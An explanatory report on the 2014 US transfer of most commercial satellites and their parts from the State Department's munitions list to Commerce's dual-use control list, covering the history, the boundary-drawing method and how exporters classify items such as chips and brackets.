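# The 2014 transfer of commercial satellites from the US Munitions List to the Commerce Control List

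## How commercial satellites came to be munitions, and what changed in 2014

In November 2014 the United States stopped treating most commercial satellites as munitions. Until then, an American company exporting a television satellite, or even a bracket for one, had to follow the same regulations as a company exporting missiles. Two rules that the State and Commerce departments published on May 13, 2014 moved most commercial satellites and their parts to the more flexible controls that Commerce applies to goods with both civil and military uses. Military and intelligence spacecraft stayed on the munitions list, along with some high-performing commercial satellites, and exports to China remained prohibited.

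### Two lists and two agencies

The State Department runs the stricter of the two American export control systems. Its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which contain the US Munitions List (USML). The USML lists "defense articles" in numbered categories, and Category XV covers spacecraft.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which now also govern exports of advanced AI chips. The EAR contain the Commerce Control List (CCL), a catalogue of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civil and military uses. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 9A515, and lists the reasons for control, which exporters use to work out which destinations need a license. With few exceptions, as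 State explained in its 2014 rule in the Federal Register, anything outside the ITAR falls under the EAR, so a satellite removed from the munitions list is still subject to export controls.

The two systems rest on statutes with different aims. Schinasi (1998), in *Export Controls*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of Congress's audit agency, traced most of their practical differences to this. The Arms Export Control Act lets State restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons without regard to commercial interests, while Commerce has to weigh trade as well. State could refuse a license simply by saying that the sale was against US interests. Commerce tied its controls to particular destinations and reasons, and worked to published deadlines. State and Defense both took part in Commerce's decisions, but Commerce took no part in State's. Schinasi judged that the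 Commerce system, by design, accepts somewhat more security risk in return for its attention to trade. Every later argument about satellites involved this trade-off.

An exporter faces more requirements when its product is classed as a munition. A company that makes defense articles has to register with DDTC and pay a fee. It then needs a license for almost every foreign sale, because the ITAR exemptions cover little beyond certain exports to Canada. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014), the Commerce half of the reform, notes that a State application must include a purchase order or contract, so the seller has to negotiate the deal before learning whether the government will allow it. A Commerce applicant can apply before negotiating, and can cover all its expected shipments to one customer under a single license that normally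 lasts four years.

Most of these reviews, at least for exports to allies, ended in approval. The Departments of Defense and State (2012), in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, reported that in 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licenses for satellite parts and components going to 36 close allies and partners. It approved 95.7 percent without adding conditions and another 4 percent with conditions. It denied the remaining 0.3 percent or returned them for lack of information. A high approval rate does not by itself prove a review useless, since exporters seldom apply for licenses they expect to be denied. But these parts were going to countries such as Britain, France and Japan, and the two departments concluded that licensing was an unneeded burden on transfers they would approve anyway.

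Under the most costly of the munitions rules, which exporters call the "see-through" rule, a munitions part keeps its status when a foreign company builds it into something else, however minor the part. A French manufacturer that installs one American valve from the munitions list in an otherwise European satellite needs the US government's permission to sell that satellite to Brazil. Commerce's rules are looser. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product normally needs no US re-export license if controlled American content makes up no more than about a quarter of its value. The see-through rule gives foreign satellite makers a reason to buy their parts elsewhere. Some European firms advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, though how much business American suppliers lost to them is disputed.

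### On and off the munitions list, 1992 to 2013

The United States has generally treated commercial satellites as defense articles since 1976, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In October 1992, the State Department first transferred some commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's control, but it kept control of satellite parts and any satellite with one of nine militarily sensitive characteristics. In October 1995, the secretary of state declined to transfer the rest. Commerce appealed to the National Security Council and the president, and in March 1996 President Clinton announced that all commercial communications satellites would be transferred to Commerce.

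Commerce published its rule accepting the satellites on October 21, 1996, according to the department's report on *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology*, and State followed in November. The arrangement had more safeguards than its later reputation suggests. To satisfy Defense and State officials, Commerce agreed to a new control on satellite exports to every destination. It also agreed that five agencies would decide license applications by majority vote. Normally, the Commerce official who chaired the group made the first decision.

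The 1996 transfer of commercial satellites to Commerce Department control lasted less than two and a half years. American manufacturers had been launching satellites on Chinese rockets, which President Reagan first permitted in 1988, and some of those rockets failed. Hughes Electronics took part in a review of a January 1995 failure. In February 1996 another rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. An insurance broker required an explanation of the failure before arranging cover for further launches, so the Chinese launch company convened a review committee and invited engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms. No US government officials took part. The rocket was more of a security concern than the satellite, because advice that makes a space launcher more reliable can also make a ballistic missile more reliable. Loral and Hughes later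 paid penalties in the tens of millions of dollars.

The chronology only weakly supports the critics in Congress who blamed the move to Commerce. Hoffner places the Intelsat failure shortly after the transfer, but Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, written at the time, puts the Loral and Hughes episode before it, and the February date supports this order. Hoffner also notes that the violations mainly concerned launch vehicle data, which a Commerce satellite license did not cover.

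Congress still reversed the transfer. *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, part of the defense authorization act that Clinton signed on October 17, 1998, ordered all satellites and related items on the Commerce list back to the munitions list from March 15, 1999. It also required Defense Department monitors, at the exporter's expense, for launches outside NATO and other major allies. When he signed the act, Clinton objected that the change was unnecessary and could hamper the industry.

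The Department of State (1999), in *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, then wrote Category XV to cover all spacecraft, including scientific and experimental satellites, and every component specifically designed or modified for them. Only the International Space Station remained under Commerce's control.

The president could ordinarily move an item from one list to the other as it became common in civil use, but the 1998 act removed that power for satellites. In 2012, the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that space items were the only dual-use goods that US law required the government to treat as munitions.

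In August 2009, President Obama ordered a broad review of export controls, which became the Export Control Reform Initiative. Its plan was to limit the munitions list to items that give the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage or otherwise warrant such strict control, and to move the rest to Commerce. The administration could move aircraft parts or vehicles on its own authority, but it needed Congress to move satellites. In section 1248 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2010, Congress told the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list. In their April 2012 risk assessment, generally called the "1248 report", the departments judged that most communications satellites and the less capable imaging satellites could safely move, and asked Congress to restore the president's authority to move satellites off the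 list.

Congress did so in section 1261 of the next year's act, which Obama signed on January 2, 2013. *Space Export Controls Update* (Wolf 2014), a Commerce official's briefing on the reform, summarized the condition attached to this authority as a ban on exporting the transferred satellites and related items to China, North Korea or any state sponsor of terrorism.

State and Commerce published paired proposals on May 24, 2013. In *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the Department of State (2013) asked the public to name any satellites in normal commercial use that the redrafted Category XV would still cover. Commerce received 38 comments on its proposal, and 20 of the commenters expressed overall support.

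### The paired rules of May 13, 2014

The final versions appeared together on May 13, 2014, so that no item would fall between the two systems on its way across. State's rule rewrote Category XV to describe more precisely which spacecraft and parts it covers. Commerce's rule created four ECCNs to receive what State let go:

- 9A515 for spacecraft, ground stations and their parts
- 9B515 for test and production equipment
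- 9D515 for software
- 9E515 for technology, meaning the know-how to develop, make or repair the hardware

Officials refer to the four together as 9x515. Both rules were "interim final", meaning they took legal effect while the agencies still took comments. The agencies were not yet satisfied with the boundaries they had set for imaging satellites and human spaceflight, and did not want to delay the rest while they worked on them.

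The rules took effect in two stages. Radiation-hardened microcircuits, which keep working under heavy doses of radiation, moved to the Commerce Control List on June 27, 2014, along with the related software and technology. Nearly everything else moved on November 10.

The chips moved to the Commerce list first because the old rule was about to apply to companies with no military or space business. Category XV had covered any radiation-hardened circuit that met five technical thresholds, and by 2014 manufacturers feared that their next generation of purely commercial chips would meet them too. These companies would then have had to register with DDTC and obtain ITAR licenses just to develop their next products. Six commenters asked for the change to take effect on the day of publication, but the agencies chose 45 days, the shortest period the law permits for a major regulatory action.

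Moving the chips to another list would have helped little under the old definition, so Commerce added a second test. A chip falls under the new entry, 9A515.d, only if it reaches the five thresholds and was "specially designed" for a defense article, for one of the military items on Commerce's own list, or for a 9A515 spacecraft or part. The entry does not cover a commercial chip that reaches the thresholds but was not specially designed for one of these uses.

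The agencies gave the rest of the industry 180 days to prepare. One commenter asked whether such a long delay was necessary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporters needed the time to study the rules, reclassify their products and update their compliance systems. A State license meant only for Category XV articles could not cover the microcircuits once they had left that category, and the paragraph that would let State license Commerce items alongside munitions did not take effect until November. For four and a half months, a company shipping these microcircuits with a munitions-list satellite had to deal with both State and Commerce. On November 10 the Office of Space Commerce, a Commerce Department unit that promotes the industry, announced that US commercial communications satellites were no longer defense articles.

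### The resulting levels of control

Before the reform, exporters of satellite parts faced much the same requirement for almost every destination, but afterwards it depended on the item and where it was going.

| Level | What falls there | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions list | Spacecraft and parts that the revised Category XV describes | DDTC registration, and a State license for nearly every destination |
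| 9x515, individual license | Most transferred items going to countries outside the closest allies; the most sensitive software and technology even to most allies | A BIS license |
| 9x515, license exception | Most transferred items going to the 36 closest allies and partners | No application, but a written commitment from the buyer |
| No license required | Most transferred items going to Canada; some less radiation-tolerant chips going to certain other countries | No license |
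| Denial | Any 9x515 item going to China | BIS refuses the application |

The exception in the third row is License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), and the 36 countries are Country Group A:5 in the EAR. Under STA, the exporter tells the buyer how the item is classified, and the buyer promises in writing to follow the EAR. One such statement can cover any number of shipments and does not have to expire. BIS preferred this to dropping the license requirement for allies because the exception leaves a record of who received what.

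The rules for exporting a bracket specially designed for a communications satellite now depend on the destination. The bracket can go to Canada without a license and to France under STA. To send it to Brazil, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a license. Exports to China are refused, even if the bracket is part of a European satellite, because the *de minimis* allowance for China is zero.

BIS expected the change to bring about 1,500 more license applications a year, and 1,935 more transactions under STA. The second figure equals the number of licenses for satellite parts that the Pentagon reviewed for the same 36 countries in 2011, so BIS seems to have assumed that virtually all of those exports would no longer need individual approval.

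## Choosing which spacecraft stay on the munitions list

The agencies sorted spacecraft mainly by what they can do, and gave much less weight to who buys them. A satellite that gathers signals intelligence stays on the munitions list even if a private company owns it, while a plain communications satellite with nothing classified aboard moves to the Commerce list even if an army buys it. For this reason, Learn Export Compliance's guide for exporters, *Satellites and Spacecraft Shift from USML to CCL* (2014), asks readers to stop calling items on the two lists "military" and "commercial".

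### What the 1248 report recommended

The boundary started from the 1248 report of April 2012, in which the Departments of Defense and State named three classes of item that Commerce could safely control:

- communications satellites without classified components
- remote sensing satellites, meaning those that observe the Earth, with performance below set limits
- the systems, parts and components of these satellites, again below set limits

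The departments argued that munitions controls on these items no longer protected much. Foreign companies sold equivalents, and no other spacefaring country controlled every part that a manufacturer had modified for a commercial satellite. When foreign builders avoided American parts, the US government also learned less about what other countries planned to put in orbit.

The departments still saw a risk in exporting the items, because a country new to space could use ordinary commercial technology to obtain its first military communications, its first images from orbit or a means of jamming satellites. They therefore wanted to keep licensing these exports, under rules closer to those of other supplier countries.

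If a country can buy an equivalent satellite elsewhere, an American license requirement will not stop it from getting one. The government can still use the requirement to track who is buying American parts and where they end up, and the departments stressed this benefit.

The departments had evidence that American controls could still block sales of the best imaging satellites. China had recently tried to buy a complete, working constellation of European imaging satellites, but US munitions rules prevented the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The departments proposed to keep that technology on the munitions list.

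### Drawing the "bright line"

The agencies turned these judgments into a list using the method the administration had approved in August 2010 for the whole munitions list. Specialists from Defense, State, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies worked through Category XV together.

They began by deciding, subjectively, which broad types of spacecraft belonged on the list. At this stage they did consider users, asking whether an item's designers had meant it for a military or intelligence purpose and whether nearly all its customers were governments. They then asked how much military or intelligence advantage the item gave, and who else could supply it. The case for keeping an item on the list was strongest if it gave a critical advantage and almost nobody outside the United States made it.

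The agencies then wrote the entries. Each entry was meant to describe an item, as far as possible, by measurable properties or precise functions that reasonable people would read in the same way. The departments called the result a "bright line". An item that matches a description is a munition, and anything else goes to Commerce. The agencies' choice of which capabilities to list thus depended partly on who usually bought them, but an exporter checking a particular satellite against the list can ignore who is buying it.

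Under one of the drafting guidelines, the agencies were to publish a lower, unclassified figure when the performance that worried them was classified. This makes some limits hard for outsiders to judge, because a limit that looks too strict to a manufacturer may have been set that way to avoid revealing the classified figure.

### The spacecraft that stayed

Paragraph (a) of the revised category, which the State Department published in the Federal Register, lists the spacecraft that stay on the munitions list, whether their use is commercial, civil or military.

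Several entries describe functions with little or no civil use. Some cover spacecraft designed to detect nuclear explosions or to withstand their effects, such as scintillation. Scintillation is a rapid flickering of radio signals that pass through a disturbed upper atmosphere. A country with such satellites could confirm a nuclear attack and keep in touch with its forces during one. Others cover anti-satellite weapons and orbiting weapons for striking targets on the ground. Any spacecraft with classified hardware or software also stays on the list.

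Another group covers intelligence and targeting. It includes spacecraft that intercept signals, identify objects from traces such as heat or radar reflections, or track objects on the ground, in the air or in space. The 2012 draft used only the word "track", but at industry's request State narrowed this to spacecraft that track "autonomously" and in "real-time". A satellite that follows a ship by itself could guide a weapon to it, whereas an ordinary imaging satellite can photograph the ship for an analyst to find later.

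The entries for Earth observation need numerical limits because mapping companies and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of instrument. For ordinary optical and infrared cameras, the limit is a telescope aperture of 0.35 meters, which industry contested from the start. Separate limits apply to hyperspectral instruments, which divide light into 40 or more bands and can tell materials apart, such as a painted vehicle and the leaves around it. In visible and short-wave infrared light, these instruments are munitions if each pixel covers less than 30 meters of ground. For instruments with wide bands in the mid-wave and long-wave infrared, the limits are 200 and 500 meters respectively.

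Radar works at night and through cloud. The category covers all radar imaging satellites except those that operate between 1 and 10 gigahertz with a bandwidth below 300 megahertz. Bandwidth determines how well a radar can separate two objects along its line of sight. The smallest separation it can detect is roughly the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or half a meter at 300 megahertz.

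An operator might try to avoid such limits by splitting a capability among several satellites. Another entry therefore covers spacecraft specially designed to fly together and work as one "virtual" satellite with any of the listed capabilities.

Satellites that broadcast positioning, navigation and timing signals, such as GPS satellites, stay on the list because the same signals can guide weapons. The State Department left off the list satellites that only broadcast corrections to another system's signals.

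The last two types are servicing craft and crewed craft. A craft that can fly up to a satellite and refuel it could also disable it. State worried that someone could use crewed craft with their own propulsion to target weapons from space. The 2012 draft covered all craft of both types, but the 2014 version covers only those with more propulsion than they need for attitude control (turning to point in the right direction). A space habitat without its own engines therefore goes to Commerce.

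The State Department dropped the draft's term "man-rated" from its final wording for crewed spacecraft. Read literally, the final wording could describe almost any satellite with a main engine, but the department's explanation refers to spacecraft designed for human flight.

Paragraph (f) keeps certain services on the munitions list even when the satellite has moved to the Commerce list. An American who helps a foreign company attach a satellite to a rocket, or investigate a failed launch, still provides a "defense service" that needs State Department approval. The 1248 report's reason is that advice from experienced engineers can help another country more than taking a satellite apart would.

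### The parts that stayed

As an example of the old category's blanket coverage of components, the Departments of Defense and State cited a solar array sized for a communications satellite. Exporters had to treat it much like a military imaging satellite. Another example was the mechanism that unfolds a satellite's antenna. Its makers have to shape it to fit one satellite, but it only moves the antenna into position, which is not a military function.

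The revised paragraph (e) instead names the parts that remain munitions. Many entries have measurable limits.

| Part | Stays on the munitions list if | Main military value |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft antennas | Over 25 meters across, or of any size if electronically scanned, adaptive in forming beams, or for interferometric radar | Picking up faint signals; radar imaging |
| Adaptive or deformable optics | Clear aperture over 0.35 meters | Sharper images |
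| Infrared detector arrays | Peak response beyond 900 nanometers | Finding vehicles and missiles |
| Attitude determination and control systems | Location accuracy, without ground reference points, of 5 meters or better from low orbit, 30 from medium orbit, 150 from geosynchronous orbit or 225 from high orbit | Fixing the coordinates of targets |
| Star trackers | Accurate to 1 arcsecond or better while tracking at 3 degrees per second or more | Precise pointing during fast turns |
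| Thrusters | Over 150 pounds of thrust (667 newtons) in a vacuum | Large, quick changes of orbit |
| Radar transmit-receive chips | Peak power over 200/f² watts, where f is the highest operating frequency in gigahertz, or fine control of signal phase | Electronically steered radar |

At 10 gigahertz, the power limit for radar chips is 2 watts. "Fine control" means more than 3 bits of phase shifting at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, and more than 4 bits above that.

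State listed other parts by technology, with no performance limit, including mechanical coolers for sensors, active vibration suppression, several kinds of atomic clock, nuclear power sources and heat shields for reentry. Control moment gyroscopes, which can swing a satellite quickly from one target to the next, also stay on the list, but reaction wheels, which turn satellites with less force, do not.

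The change removed far more items from the US Munitions List than it kept. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), published shortly before the final rules, listed 16 critical technologies that would stay on the list. Officials expected thousands of types of parts, and hundreds of thousands of specific parts, to move to the Commerce Control List.

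One entry, based on funding more than capability, covers secondary and hosted payloads (additional instruments that a satellite carries) if the Defense Department paid for their development. In The Space Review's *Export control reform enters the home stretch* (2013), an unnamed industry source called it "not smart" to sort payloads by funding source instead of technology. State kept the funding-based entry but delayed it by six months. It also exempted payloads whose contracts describe them as intended for both military and civil use, and let companies ask for individual rulings.

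### Requests the agencies refused

Some commenters asked State to release spacecraft with an established commercial use. State refused because it considered capability a better guide than end use for deciding which technologies need protection. For the same reason, it refused to exempt amateur radio satellites. This probably had little effect on amateurs, because a small radio satellite with none of the listed capabilities moves to Commerce anyway.

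Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a similar request to control purely commercial items less strictly on the department's own list. It said that any satellite has global reach and could carry a different payload, and that the technology in commercial satellites is most of what another country needs to establish a worrying presence in space.

State also refused to exempt commercial servicing craft, saying the technology was too new for the rule to have any commercial effect. This is a weak reason, because a rule can shape a new industry before it makes many sales. The National Space Society's *NSS Response to State Department Request for Public Comment on ITAR* (2013) had pointed out that a Canadian company was already developing a way to refuel satellites in orbit. A better argument for control is that a servicing craft could disable another satellite, which is a risk whatever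 the size of the market.

The hardest dispute concerned crewed vehicles. XCOR Aerospace and Virgin Galactic were developing craft for suborbital flights and hoped to sell or operate them abroad. XCOR's chief operating officer, Andrew Nelson, told a conference in 2013 that listing crewed vehicles was "a backwards step" and warned that the United States could lose its advantage before the market opened.

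In its final rule, State replied to industry's comments that even a suborbital launch requires items in Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles. The regime calls for the greatest restraint on exports in this category. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that the technology for sending a commercial vehicle into space and bringing it back is often the same technology that would deliver a weapon of mass destruction, and that it could not yet distinguish the two. After the rules were published, the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade association, objected that almost all commercial human spacecraft were still munitions, although many used off-the-shelf technology.

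On launch and reentry, the agencies have the better argument. A rocket built from off-the-shelf parts can still carry a warhead, even if its maker sells seats to tourists. Nelson's comparison with satellite makers, who he said had suffered under the munitions rules, is also imperfect. The Space Review noted that European companies were competing for communications satellite orders by the late 1990s, whereas in 2013 nearly all development of commercial crewed suborbital craft was in the United States. Under the agencies' method, a lack of foreign suppliers was a reason for stricter control.

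The argument is weaker for crewed craft that travel only in space. A vehicle that a rocket carries into orbit, and that never returns to Earth, has no obvious means of delivering a warhead. State's concern about targeting weapons from space seems to apply equally to an uncrewed satellite with similar engines, which may be a Commerce item. The National Space Society had suggested that the munitions list cover crewed craft only if they had enough propulsion and heat shielding to reach chosen places on Earth, and that it also cover habitats designed to carry weapons. This proposal fits the missile danger more closely than the final rule does. The agencies came closer to the proposal when they released habitats without propulsion from the munitions list, and Commerce asked for comments on whether most civil spacecraft could eventually move to its own list.

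### Why the Commerce list kept a catch-all

The munitions category became a "positive list", which covers only the items listed or described in it. A part not listed in paragraph (e) leaves the munitions list even if its maker designed it for a spy satellite. It normally falls under 9A515.x on the Commerce list, a catch-all for parts specially designed for spacecraft on either list. The main exception is parts with their own entries elsewhere.

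One commenter asked Commerce to write a positive list as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused because the old Category XV had been a catch-all, so only another catch-all could keep control of everything removed from it. Without one, many unnamed parts would have moved directly from the munitions list to EAR99, the residual class of goods that exporters can send to most destinations without a license.

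The catch-all also makes omissions from the munitions list less dangerous, so the list does not have to be complete from the first day. If the agencies forget to name a sensitive part, Commerce still controls it while they correct the entry.

But whether a part falls into the catch-all depends on why someone designed it, which measurements alone cannot settle. The reformers had tried to remove this same problem from the munitions list. Commerce first proposed to cover "space-qualified" parts, but companies worried that an ordinary component might become controlled simply by passing a test for use in space. Commerce switched to "specially designed" and argued that the term's new definition was objective enough to reduce the usual drawbacks of a catch-all.

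### Munitions parts inside Commerce satellites

Under the see-through rule, a single munitions-listed part could have returned an otherwise ordinary satellite to State's control. After commenters raised the problem, State and Commerce added matching notes to their lists. A satellite on the Commerce list now stays there when it contains munitions-listed parts, unless those parts make it one of the spacecraft described in paragraph (a). Commerce's rules also apply to a listed part once it is an integral piece of the satellite.

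An American company that makes a 30-meter antenna for a communications satellite needs State's permission to ship the antenna alone to a customer in Japan. If the company builds the antenna into the satellite and exports the whole spacecraft, Commerce's rules apply instead. State cited this note when it refused a request to raise the antenna limit from 25 to 35 meters. The 25-meter limit therefore matters most to companies that sell large antennas separately.

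A whole satellite is a munition if its primary or secondary payload performs a function listed in paragraph (a), such as autonomous missile tracking. The primary payload performs the satellite's main mission, while a secondary payload is additional equipment that the designers planned as part of the satellite from the outset. A hosted payload, which uses spare room and power for an independent mission, does not determine the satellite's classification. The satellite can remain a Commerce item even if its hosted payload performs one of the listed functions.

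This is a considerable exception to the principle of control by capability. Two satellites could carry the same missile-tracking sensor and fall on different lists because one was designed to carry it and the other had spare capacity to rent out. The exception lets the military place sensors on commercial satellites without turning the satellites into munitions. The US Air Force had already launched its first commercially hosted payload, on a European rocket, before the 1248 report appeared. A company that exports such a sensor separately still needs a State Department license.

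## Classifying an item and finding whether it needs a license

Before shipping a satellite or a part abroad, an exporter has to classify it by finding the entry that covers it on one of the two lists. The exporter then checks whether items in that entry need a license for the destination country. The destination doesn't affect the classification, so a bracket in entry 9A515.x stays in that entry whether the buyer is in Toronto or Beijing.

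Three items show how the procedure works under the November 2014 rules: a communications satellite with nothing classified aboard, a microcircuit that still works after a total radiation dose of 200,000 rads, and a bracket designed to hold equipment inside that satellite.

### The order of review

The regulations require exporters to check the lists in a set sequence, called the order of review, starting with the munitions list. According to the Office of Space Commerce and Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to U.S. Export Controls for the Commercial Space Industry* (2017), a guidebook for new space companies, the exporter picks the category that fits the item's general character and compares the item with each entry in turn. For most space hardware, that category is XV. Exporters may also have to check Category IV, which covers rockets, and Category XI, which covers custom microcircuits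 specially designed for defense articles.

If no munitions entry describes the item, the exporter turns to the Commerce list and reads it in this order:

1. The paragraphs of 9x515 that describe particular items, along with those of the "600 series", a group of entries for less sensitive military goods that have also left the munitions list.
2. The catch-all paragraphs of the same entries, such as 9A515.x.
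3. All the other ECCNs.
4. EAR99, for anything still unclassified.

The sequence matters because several entries can describe the same item. A radiation-hardened microcircuit may match both 9A515.d and 3A001, an older entry for electronic components. In that case 9A515.d takes priority, so a chip just removed from the munitions list cannot be classified under a less strict entry.

Exporters normally classify their own products. A company that cannot tell which list applies can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. It can also ask BIS to classify an item on the Commerce list. According to the guidebook, State's rulings are largely unnecessary for space items now that Category XV describes what it covers.

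### The paragraphs of 9A515

| Paragraph | What it covers |
|---|---|
| .a | Spacecraft outside Category XV, such as most communications satellites, the less capable imaging satellites, rovers, habitats and deep-space probes |
| .b | Equipment on the ground for controlling .a spacecraft, and simulators for training their operators, if specially designed for the purpose |
| .d | The most radiation-hardened microcircuits, if specially designed for a defense article, a 600 series item or a 9A515 item |
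| .e | Less hardened microcircuits, if specially designed for a Category XV article or a 9A515 item |
| .f | Space suits that can operate at 55,000 feet |
| .x | Other parts, components, accessories and attachments specially designed for Category XV or 9A515 items |
| .y | Minor parts that the government has moved out of .x |

The International Space Station and its parts have their own entry, 9A004. BIS meant to put space suits in 9A515 but accidentally left out the paragraph for them. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) corrected the omission on the day most of the new rules took effect.

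A microcircuit falls under .d only if it meets all five of these thresholds:

- It tolerates a total dose of 500,000 rads.
- It keeps working during a burst of 500 million rads per second, such as a nuclear explosion might cause.
- It tolerates 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimeter.
- Heavy ions in geosynchronous orbit cause no more than 10⁻¹⁰ uncorrected errors per bit per day.
- A flow of 10⁷ high-energy protons per square centimeter causes no more than 10⁻³ uncorrected errors per part.

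The limits for .e are lower. The total dose must be at least 100,000 rads but less than 500,000, and the chip must survive strikes by single particles that would make an ordinary chip short-circuit or burn out. The regulations set the single-particle limit at 80 MeV-cm²/mg of linear energy transfer, the energy that a particle deposits along its path. The 200,000-rad chip is within the dose range, so it belongs in .e if it also meets the single-particle limit and its maker specially designed it for a satellite.

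If the same chip withstands particles only up to 60 MeV-cm²/mg, no paragraph of 9A515 covers it, because the catch-all, .x, excludes microcircuits. The chip then belongs in another ECCN or in EAR99, depending on its technical characteristics.

The .x catch-all has other exclusions because exporters check it before the ordinary entries, and it would otherwise cover every part made for a satellite. Most star trackers therefore stay in 7A004 and 7A104, and space-qualified solar cells stay in 3A001.

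Paragraph .y was empty when BIS created it. A company that thinks a part in .x is too trivial for strict control can ask BIS to move it to .y, and several agencies must review the change.

### The "specially designed" test

The bracket's classification depends on whether it is "specially designed" for the satellite. The regulations define this term in two stages, which officials call "catch and release".

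The catch covers any item that, as a result of its development, has the properties responsible for meeting a controlled level of performance. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) advises exporters to go straight to the second, broader test when they consider a catch-all paragraph. Almost everything on a satellite meets that test, so the result usually depends on the releases.

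A part that meets any one of six conditions is not specially designed:

1. The government has already ruled that it is not.
2. It is one of a short list of minor parts.
3. It is equivalent to a part used in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production.
4. Its developers knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products.
5. Its developers made it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product in mind.
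6. Its developers knew that it would go only into uncontrolled products.

"Uncontrolled" here means EAR99 or subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which affect few destinations. For the last three conditions, the exporter needs documents from the time of development to show what the developers knew.

The list of minor parts in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder. A screw is exempt as a fastener even if its maker designed it for a spy satellite. Brackets are not on the list, and a bracket is not exempt merely because it is simple or cheap. BIS avoided words such as "insignificant" in the releases because exporters would have disagreed about the meaning of those words.

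The purpose-made bracket therefore belongs in 9A515.x, but a bracket adapted from an existing part might not. In its FAQs, BIS gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled civil aircraft. If a company changes only the pump's shape to fit a military aircraft, the pump is still "equivalent" to the civil part and remains exempt, but it loses the exemption if the company also changes the fuel flow rate. By the same reasoning, a company could move the bolt holes on an ordinary truck bracket to fit a satellite without making the bracket specially designed, but strengthening it to survive a launch would probably end the exemption.

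The equivalence condition also helps when a part's original purpose is unknown, as can happen when a distributor sells a component that another company developed twenty years ago. If manufacturers now use the component in ordinary consumer goods, its history no longer matters. The conditions based on the developers' knowledge are harder to apply, because two identical parts can get different results depending on what their developers knew and wrote down.

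State and Commerce define "specially designed" in almost the same way, but they compare a part with different products. A part can fall outside State's definition if its equivalent is in production for anything not on the munitions list, including a commercial communications satellite. Under Commerce's definition, the communications satellite does not count because it is subject to national security controls. A part can therefore fall outside State's definition and still meet Commerce's. BIS warns that this often happens, and that an exporter may have to apply the test three times to one item: once for the munitions list, once for the 600 series and once for the rest of the Commerce list.

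### Mistakes in classification

Classification depends on the item, but some exporters look at the customer instead. The guidebook gives the example of a satellite that tracks ships by picking up the identification signals they broadcast. One entry in Category XV covers spacecraft that track moving objects autonomously and in real time, but only if they use imaging, infrared, radar or laser systems. This satellite uses none of these, so the entry does not cover it, even if a navy buys the data.

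The customer matters later, because the EAR separately restrict particular users and uses. These restrictions can require a license even when the item and country do not. In its 2014 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a warning sign for satellite parts. A seller should be suspicious if a customer orders enough parts to service a hundred satellites in a country that has only two.

The term "space-qualified" also causes mistakes. In the EAR it means designed, manufactured or successfully tested for operation more than 100 kilometers above the Earth. BIS dropped the term from the catch-all before the final rule, so passing a test, or even flying in space, does not put a part in 9A515.x.

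The term "space-qualified" still appears in some older entries for electronics and sensors. If one of four identical components passes a test, the test makes only that one space-qualified, regardless of who ran it or whether it took place in the United States. But if the maker specially designed all four for use in space, they are all space-qualified without any test.

This definition fits radiation testing poorly. Such tests destroy the parts, so manufacturers test samples from a batch and fly the others. Two commenters pointed out that the flight parts would therefore not count as tested. BIS kept the wording because it came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among supplier countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

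### Equipment, software and technology

The other three 9x515 entries cover what a company needs to make, run or repair the hardware. Their license requirements often differ from those for the hardware.

9B515 covers test and production equipment only if it is specially designed for whole spacecraft or for parts that remain on the munitions list, so it does not cover a machine for testing the bracket. The entry also covers chambers that reproduce the near-vacuum of space, if they are specially designed for spacecraft.

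Paragraph .a of 9D515 covers ordinary software, and paragraph .b covers sensitive source code. Source code is the form of a program that people can read and change. Paragraph .b includes code specially designed to control a satellite's flight, calculate its orbit precisely or diagnose its faults. Paragraphs .d and .e cover software for the two classes of microcircuit.

9E515 covers technology and follows the same pattern. Paragraph .a covers technology for developing, producing, installing, repairing or overhauling most 9A515 hardware, and .b covers technology for writing and fixing the source code in 9D515.b. The 2013 proposal had put more development and production technology in the stricter paragraph .b. After three commenters objected, BIS moved it to .a, except for technology for the microcircuits, which has its own paragraphs, .d and .e.

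BIS also dropped controls on most know-how for operating and maintaining a satellite. An American engineer can explain to a foreign operator how to raise a satellite into its final orbit without releasing 9E515.a technology. Working out why the satellite has failed unexpectedly is different, because "repair" includes solving problems in orbit that go beyond established procedures. The data a satellite sends about its temperature, position or battery charge is not controlled technology, and neither are its raw images.

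### Finding whether the item needs a license

Each ECCN links its reasons for control to columns of the Commerce Country Chart. The exporter finds the destination on the chart and checks those columns. If any of them is marked, the item needs a license or a license exception.

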